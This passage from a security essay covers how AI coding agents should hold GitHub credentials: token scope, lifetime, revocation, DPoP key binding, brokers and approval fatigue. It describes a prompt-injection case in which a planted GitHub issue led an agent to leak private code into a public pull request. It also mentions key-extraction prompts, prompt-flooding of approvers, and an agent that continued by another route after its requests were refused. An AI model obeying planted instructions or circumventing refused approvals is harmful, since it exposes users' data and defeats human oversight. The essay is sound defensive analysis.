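Under mediated use, the proxy returns only GitHub's responses, so hostile code inside the agent can obtain no more than a stranger who has misled the model. The code is still more dangerous, because it can send requests without persuading the model.

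An attacker who controls the operating system can normally read the memory of every process running on it. AGNTCY says that SHADI doesn't protect against this attacker, and Jin and colleagues say the same of CapSeal, as does Ganesan of the Agent Authenticator. A proxy on another machine is the exception in the table, because the attacker can send it requests but can't read its memory.

Most of the table follows from how the modes work, and few experiments have tested it. Jin and colleagues ran scripted prompts that tried to make an agent reveal an API key. The key leaked in every trial where the agent held it and in no trial where CapSeal's broker held it. The confidence intervals suggest about 100 trials per setting. Jin and colleagues also tried to have the key used outside its permitted hosts and paths, but this failed in every setting, even without a broker, so the experiment doesn't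 show whether a broker reduces misuse.

### Why a stolen token works the same in every mode

GitHub doesn't know whether SHADI delivered a token to curl or the developer pasted it into a chat. A copy taken from curl's memory can therefore do everything that a copy taken from a `.env` file can do. As a rough formula:

expected damage = P(theft | mode) × damage(scope, lifetime)

The delivery mode affects how likely a token is to be stolen. The damage after a theft depends on which repositories and actions the token covers and how long it stays valid.

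Scope also limits what an attacker can do without a copy of the credential. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, an attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue copied material from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. The attacker didn't need to steal the token, and mediated use alone would probably not have prevented the leak, because a proxy would have added the token to each of these requests.

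*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much unneeded authority such an agent has. With GitHub's older "classic" token and its broad `repo` permission, an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can open. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack.

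### An invented example: 40 repositories for 90 days, or one for an hour

Suppose the developer can reach 40 repositories and gives the agent a token that covers all of them for 90 days. A thief who copies it on the first day can use it for 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours. Across 40 repositories, that is 86,400 repository-hours of access. A token for one repository that lasts an hour gives the thief at most one repository-hour.

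The agent would need many one-hour tokens, so comparing totals is fairer. If it does six tasks a day for 90 days, it needs 540 tokens, which together allow 540 repository-hours of access. The single broad token still allows 160 times as much. If the tasks never overlap, a valid token exists for only a quarter of the 90 days, and malware that searches the laptop overnight may find only expired tokens.

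For theft of code, scope usually matters more than lifetime, although repository-hours count them equally. Copying a repository often takes minutes or less, so a thief with a one-hour token for all 40 repositories could take most or all of the code. A long lifetime is more useful to an attacker who wants to wait, perhaps to insert a malicious change just before a release.

A short lifetime does little against malware that stays on the machine, because the malware can copy each new token as it arrives. The tokens would still give it access only to the repositories that the agent works on.

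### Issuing a token for each task

GitHub can issue the one-hour token in this example. The operator registers a GitHub App, an identity for software, and installs it on every repository the agent might need. For each task, a broker asks GitHub for an installation access token, which expires after an hour. The broker can limit the token to specific repositories and permissions, such as writing code and opening pull requests in one repository.

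Both limits are optional. If the broker omits the repository list, the token covers every repository in the installation, and if it omits the permissions, the token has all of the App's permissions. A programmer who forgets both fields gets a token that is still short-lived but has the installation's full access.

Personal access tokens are easier to make too powerful. A classic token can reach every repository its owner can access, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. Fine-grained tokens can be limited to selected repositories, but they can be set never to expire unless an organisation or enterprise forbids it. By default, organisations limit fine-grained tokens to 366 days and set no limit for classic ones, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*.

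Other services set their own minimum lifetimes. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that issues a credential for each approved action and refuses if someone has since revoked the approval. The paper gives 900 seconds as the shortest lifetime available on Amazon's cloud, so even a credential for a single action remains valid for 15 minutes.

An expiry time rarely matches the length of a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may outlast the task or expire in the middle of it. If the agent finishes by opening its pull request after five minutes, a one-hour token is valid for another 55 minutes. The broker can prevent this by revoking the token when the task finishes.

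A narrow token also gets in the way when the agent's needs change. The agent that only had to summarise issues may next have to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent borrow extra permissions within limits set by its owner. Each permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and the agent pays from a budget for every minute it holds the permission. The price rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of abilities, by a factor of

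s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. In their example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things outside. With one of these, the factor is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer always refuses the third.

The session keeps its history even after the agent returns a permission, because whatever the agent has read is still in the model context. This rule is sensible, and covers a risk that ordinary token expiry does not account for, but it is strict. If the agent had read both private code and a stranger's web page, the issuer would not let it open a pull request. Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that a model would use such a budget sensibly.

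### What revocation stops

If the developer notices a theft, they can revoke the token before it expires. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub also automatically revokes a valid token that someone pushes to a public repository or public gist. This helps if the model writes the token into a script and uploads it there. GitHub doesn't list pull-request descriptions, where the stranger asked the agent to put the token in the injected comment.

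Anyone who finds a leaked token can also report it to GitHub without logging in, and GitHub then revokes it. GitHub lists personal access tokens among the types this service covers, but not installation tokens, which may well expire before anyone finds them.

Revocation is less disruptive if the agent has its own token, because revoking one it shares with the developer also stops the developer's other tools that use it. A separate credential could also let GitHub identify who is acting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending existing login standards so that a credential identifies the agent, the person it acts for and its permissions. A service could then restrict the agent without restricting the person.

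Revoking a token stops new requests that use it, but the effects of an attacker's earlier requests can persist. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can survive revocation, including credentials derived from the token, cached permission checks and work that a service has already accepted. On GitHub, an attacker could use a stolen token with sufficient permissions to add a scheduled workflow, a job that GitHub later runs with a separate token.

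Zhu and Wang tested whether an already scheduled action still goes through after someone shuts down an agent's task. It did when they only cancelled the task, and also when they only stopped issuing new authority. It failed when they added a barrier at the point where the action takes effect. The tests were small and involved no real service provider. Still, a developer who revokes a leaked GitHub token should also check for new workflows, new collaborators and recently merged changes.

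### Binding a token to a key

A thief can't use a copied token if the service also demands proof of a key that the thief doesn't have. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to do this for OAuth, a standard that many services use to issue access tokens. The specification is also known as RFC 9449, and it works as follows:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and signs its request for a token with the private one.
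2. The issuing server binds the token to the public key.
3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the signature against the key bound to the token, and rejects the request if any of these details is wrong.

If the model printed such a token in a public comment, readers couldn't use it. A stolen proof is also of little use, because it works only for the method and address it was created for, and normally only for a short time.

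DPoP's protection depends on where the program keeps its private key. If the key is in an environment variable next to the token, an attacker who runs `printenv` gets both. A key in secure hardware is much harder to copy, but a malicious plugin in the agent process can still use the hardware to sign. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run code inside the client can create valid proofs for as long as the client is online. In many of the cases where the table says an attacker can copy the token, DPoP with a hardware key would therefore limit the attacker to using it through the client, but would not prevent that use.

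The attacker can also use the key to sign proofs dated in the future and take them away with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied. Without this requirement, the proofs work until the token expires, so key-bound tokens should have short lifetimes too.

DPoP doesn't sign the body of a request. For the pull-request task, the proof would cover the address that receives pull requests but not the title, description or branch. A proof made for one pull request therefore doesn't show whether the developer wanted that pull request.

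A developer can't add DPoP on their own, because the service has to issue the bound tokens and check the proofs. Under GitHub's instructions, programs send installation tokens as ordinary bearer tokens, so the developer in the running example has to rely on scope, lifetime and revocation.

### What developers do now

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 40% of surveyed developers give agents persistent access to systems or credentials, which nobody revokes when the task ends. The online survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development or engineering.

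The survey comes from 1Password, which sells credential management tools and, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, is building a credential broker for agents. The answers are self-reported, but the 40% figure is fairly believable because respondents had little reason to exaggerate a bad habit. It doesn't show how much access the lingering credentials gave.

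The survey also shows why people avoid short credential lifetimes. Asked about service accounts, API keys and other software identities, 38% of respondents said credential problems such as expiry had caused disruptions or delays at their company, and 34% reported credentials that nobody had replaced or that stayed active longer than intended. One network administrator told 1Password that an agent with an expired credential had caused a major outage, which took a long time to trace because the company had hardly any logs for such accounts. Asked what they would need to expand their use of agents confidently, 47% chose credentials that expire after each task.

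Other measurements suggest excess access is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Ganesan cites a study by Astrix, another security vendor, in which 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth.

Agent protocols don't necessarily limit a token's scope or lifetime. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, uses OAuth but doesn't require short expiry times for sensitive operations, according to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), and its tokens typically grant more access than an agent needs.

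### The costs of tighter control

Short-lived tokens can break tools that expect a credential to stay the same. A program that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` once at startup will fail when the token expires, even if a new one is available. In April 2026, GitHub began moving installation tokens to a new format and warned that applications expecting exactly 40 characters might not handle the new tokens. A filter that removes only 40-character tokens from the agent's output could also miss them.

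Mediation also requires changes to existing tools. CapSeal runs approved SSH commands itself instead of forwarding ssh-agent to the AI agent, so workflows that rely on forwarding have to change. Speed is a much smaller concern. In Jin and colleagues' local tests, the broker added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

People are probably a greater constraint than speed, because a narrow token leads to more requests for extra access, and somebody has to judge them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an analysis of 290 reports of incidents with agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent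 act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear.

An attacker can exploit this fatigue by sending many prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this attack on a simulated approver. It always succeeded when the system set no limit on prompts, and it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time for most designs with limits. Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the system keeps the important ones. For the pull-request task, the operator could approve the narrow token in advance and be prompted only for merging, deleting or inviting collaborators.

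*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Past approvals could therefore be a poor basis for widening an agent's access automatically. This is also a problem for Parkinson and colleagues' plan, in which repeated demand can lead the owner to approve a larger baseline. Refusing a prompt isn't always effective either, as one practitioner found after refusing several requests and watching the agent carry on by another route. A narrow token still limits the agent in that situation, because GitHub rejects requests outside the token's scope whichever route the agent takes.

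A broker that issues all these tokens becomes an attractive target. To get installation tokens, it needs the GitHub App's private key, which doesn't expire after an hour and can produce tokens for every repository in the installation. Anyone who steals the key can bypass all the narrow scopes. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, lists the credential broker among the components that an attacker must not be able to modify, and says that a compromised issuer can still authorise harmful actions.

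Jin and colleagues suggest moving the broker's sensitive parts into a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the operating system can't read, but their prototype doesn't do this. An operator can also limit what a stolen key exposes by creating several GitHub Apps, each with its own key, broker and small group of repositories. If four brokers each covered ten of the developer's 40 repositories, a thief who stole one key could reach only ten. For this to work, the brokers must run on separate machines or under accounts that can't read each other's keys.
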